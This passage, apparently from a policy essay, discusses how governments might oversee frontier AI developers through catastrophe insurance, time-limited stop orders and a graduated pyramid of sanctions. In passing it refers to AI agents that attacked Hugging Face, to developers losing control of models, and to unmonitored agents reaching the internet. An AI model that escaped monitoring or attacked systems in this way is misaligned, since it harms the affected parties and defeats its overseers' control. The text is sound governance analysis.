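| A few large customers, which insurers can afford to inspect | Met |
| Clear and preferably strict liability | Not met, since courts have hardly ruled on such cases |
| Insurers with a lot to lose from a catastrophe | Not met, because ordinary policies exclude or cap most of these losses |
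| A specialised insurer, ideally owned by its customers | Unlikely without government action |
| Dangers that insurers can foresee | Partly met |

The last condition matters because insurers have a mixed record with new dangers. In 2017 two cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims on cyber policies that year came to only about a third of the premiums. Life insurers, which had planned for pandemics, also coped fairly well with COVID-19. But property and cyber insurers lost heavily because they had not recognised that a pandemic could affect them. Insurers may similarly manage the AI dangers they have identified and miss others.

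Trout therefore recommends requiring only the leading developers to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover each. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, but probably not much more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear operators did, and threaten to make existing insurers pool the risk if the developers refused.

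Even then, an insurer with $2 billion at stake would save only $10 million on average if a developer cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident by half a percentage point. It could not offer a discount anywhere near the $1 billion that the delay would cost. Insurers are more likely to insist on cheap precautions, such as monitoring every internal test, just as cyber insurers already refuse customers without secure logins. Monitoring alone might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

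Insurers can also save money by helping a customer avoid blame rather than prevent accidents. Trout cites research on cyber insurance which found that lawyers hid damaging information about security failures. This is one reason to prefer strict liability, under which a company can't avoid paying by hiding evidence of carelessness. An AI insurer should also have to tell the regulator about serious dangers it discovers.

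### Stopping a model before it does harm

A stop order can halt a test that is already going wrong, whereas fines, lawsuits and insurance can only discourage future breaches. It also works on a company that can't pay a fine or doesn't expect one. The government showed in June 2026 that it could take Anthropic's models off the market within a day, but it had published no rule for when it would do so. A law on stop orders would need to settle at least five matters.

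The trigger for a penalty should be specific enough for a developer to recognise in advance. A regulator might be able to act when a model crosses a published danger threshold without the required safeguards, when a developer loses control of a model, or when a developer refuses to give auditors access to a model. A phrase such as "unacceptable risk" would leave too much to the official who interprets it.

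The evidence required should depend on how long the order lasts. Suppose each week without a model costs $100 million, and stopping a dangerous model prevents $5 billion of harm on average. A two-week order costs $200 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 4%. If the danger would take 26 weeks to fix, the order costs $2.6 billion and the chance has to be above 52%. Officials could therefore issue a short order on reasonable suspicion, but would have to show that the danger was more likely than not before extending it for months.

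A deadline stops a temporary measure from becoming permanent by neglect. An emergency order might expire after 14 days unless a court extended it. The regulator would also have to give written reasons within a day or two and state what the developer must do to get the order lifted.

An appeal should reach a judge within days, and the judge should have an independent technical adviser and a way to examine secret evidence. The order would normally stay in force in the meantime, because the model could cause harm before the court ruled. Paying developers for losses from groundless orders would make officials more careful, though perhaps too careful to act in an emergency.

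The regulator's powers must cover models that a company uses only internally. Powers limited to public releases would not have stopped most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The regulator should be able to halt training, testing and internal use, and to make the company preserve the model and its records for investigators.

An order can restrict a model without shutting it down entirely. Anderljung and colleagues would use the results of a risk assessment to decide whether a developer releases a model freely, releases it with extra safeguards or withholds it. A regulator could likewise cut off a model's internet access or suspend one feature while customers kept using the rest. However, if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the regulator has to act before they are published.

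### Should officials have this power?

A new regulator could begin by issuing stop orders only for violations that don't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is. An inspector can establish that a company left its monitoring off, or refused access to an auditor, without being able to build a model. Critics reasonably doubt that officials know enough to use stop orders well, since qualified evaluators are scarce, so the regulator could add thresholds for dangerous capabilities as it hired more experts.

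A more serious worry is that officials could use a safety power to punish a company they dislike. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it acted in June. Courts are only a partial safeguard, because a developer may not dare to sue. An automatic deadline helps more, because the order lapses even if nobody sues. The law could also require the regulator to check whether rival models have the same fault and explain publicly why it stopped one model and not the others.

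Critics also argue that delays help foreign rivals, and repeated orders against American companies could shrink their lead over China. This is a good argument against long orders based on weak evidence, but it is less convincing against a two-week pause to regain control of a model or secure its weights. Stealing the weights would help a foreign government catch up faster than a two-week pause would. A judge could consider foreign competition before extending an order, and the regulator could apply the same rules to foreign models offered in the United States.

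These replies show how a public law could limit stop orders, a power the government has already used without such a law, but they don't make that power safe in any government's hands.

### From warning to prohibition

Companies would fight a regulator over small mistakes if it used its harshest power for every breach, and some would ignore it if it only gave advice. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, recommend starting with persuasion, escalating if the company doesn't respond, and easing off once it cooperates. They picture sanctions as a pyramid, with mild, often-used ones at the bottom and severe, rarely needed ones at the top. They expect regulators to be able to "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks".

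Suppose a developer has promised to monitor every internal test of its models' hacking abilities. An auditor discovers that three of the last forty tests ran without monitoring. If the developer kept making things worse, the regulator might respond as follows:

| What the developer does | What the regulator does |
|---|---|
| Blames a software error and promises to fix it | Issues a warning and asks for proof within two weeks |
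| Misses the deadline | Orders another audit at the developer's expense |
| Runs ten more unmonitored tests to meet a launch date | Imposes a fine that exceeds the gain divided by the chance of detection |
| Pays the fine and carries on | Issues a stop order against all hacking tests without monitoring |
| Ignores the order | Halts all training and internal use of the model |
| Secretly continues elsewhere | Bars the company from training frontier models and prosecutes executives who lied |

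Most cases should end in the first row. If the developer started monitoring its tests after the fine and passed two further audits, the regulator would return to routine inspections. Braithwaite (2007) argues in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* that a tax authority that people consider legitimate seldom needs to use its strongest powers, because taxpayers know it has them. An AI regulator with secret rules would find it harder to earn that legitimacy.

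The steps also need to be far enough apart. If a developer already faced the maximum penalty for three unmonitored tests, it would have little more to lose by running thirty. And the regulator must be willing to use the penalties at the top of the pyramid. A threat to close a developer that hospitals, banks and the armed forces rely on may not be believable, so narrower stop orders may provide most of the deterrence.

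Catastrophic risks require an exception to the usual model, which *Consequences of Tit‑for‑Tat Enforcement* describes as one where regulators always begin at the bottom. Starting there would be reckless if one of the unmonitored agents had already reached the internet. The regulator would have to stop the test first and decide later whether the developer deserved a warning or a fine. This exception fits the spirit of Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, since they say that no approach suits every situation.

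They also suggest strengthening companies' own rules through "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its rules, a public body approves them, and the state steps in if the company fails to enforce them. California's SB 53 is similar, but no public body has to approve a developer's framework. If one did, it could reject a promise to consult outside experts "where appropriate" and ask for a commitment that an auditor can check.

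The evidence for graduated sanctions comes from other fields. Braithwaite's web page *responsive regulation* lists studies that he says show the approach works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. But he helped to invent the approach, and results from industries where regulators can learn from many small violations may not apply to one where a single violation could be disastrous.

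Close cooperation also risks capture, especially if the same few officials deal with the same few developers every week. Ayres and Braithwaite would give public-interest groups a formal role in watching both sides. In AI, these groups could see the regulator's warnings and the companies' replies, with trade secrets and security details removed, and object if a developer received a fourth warning for the same breach.
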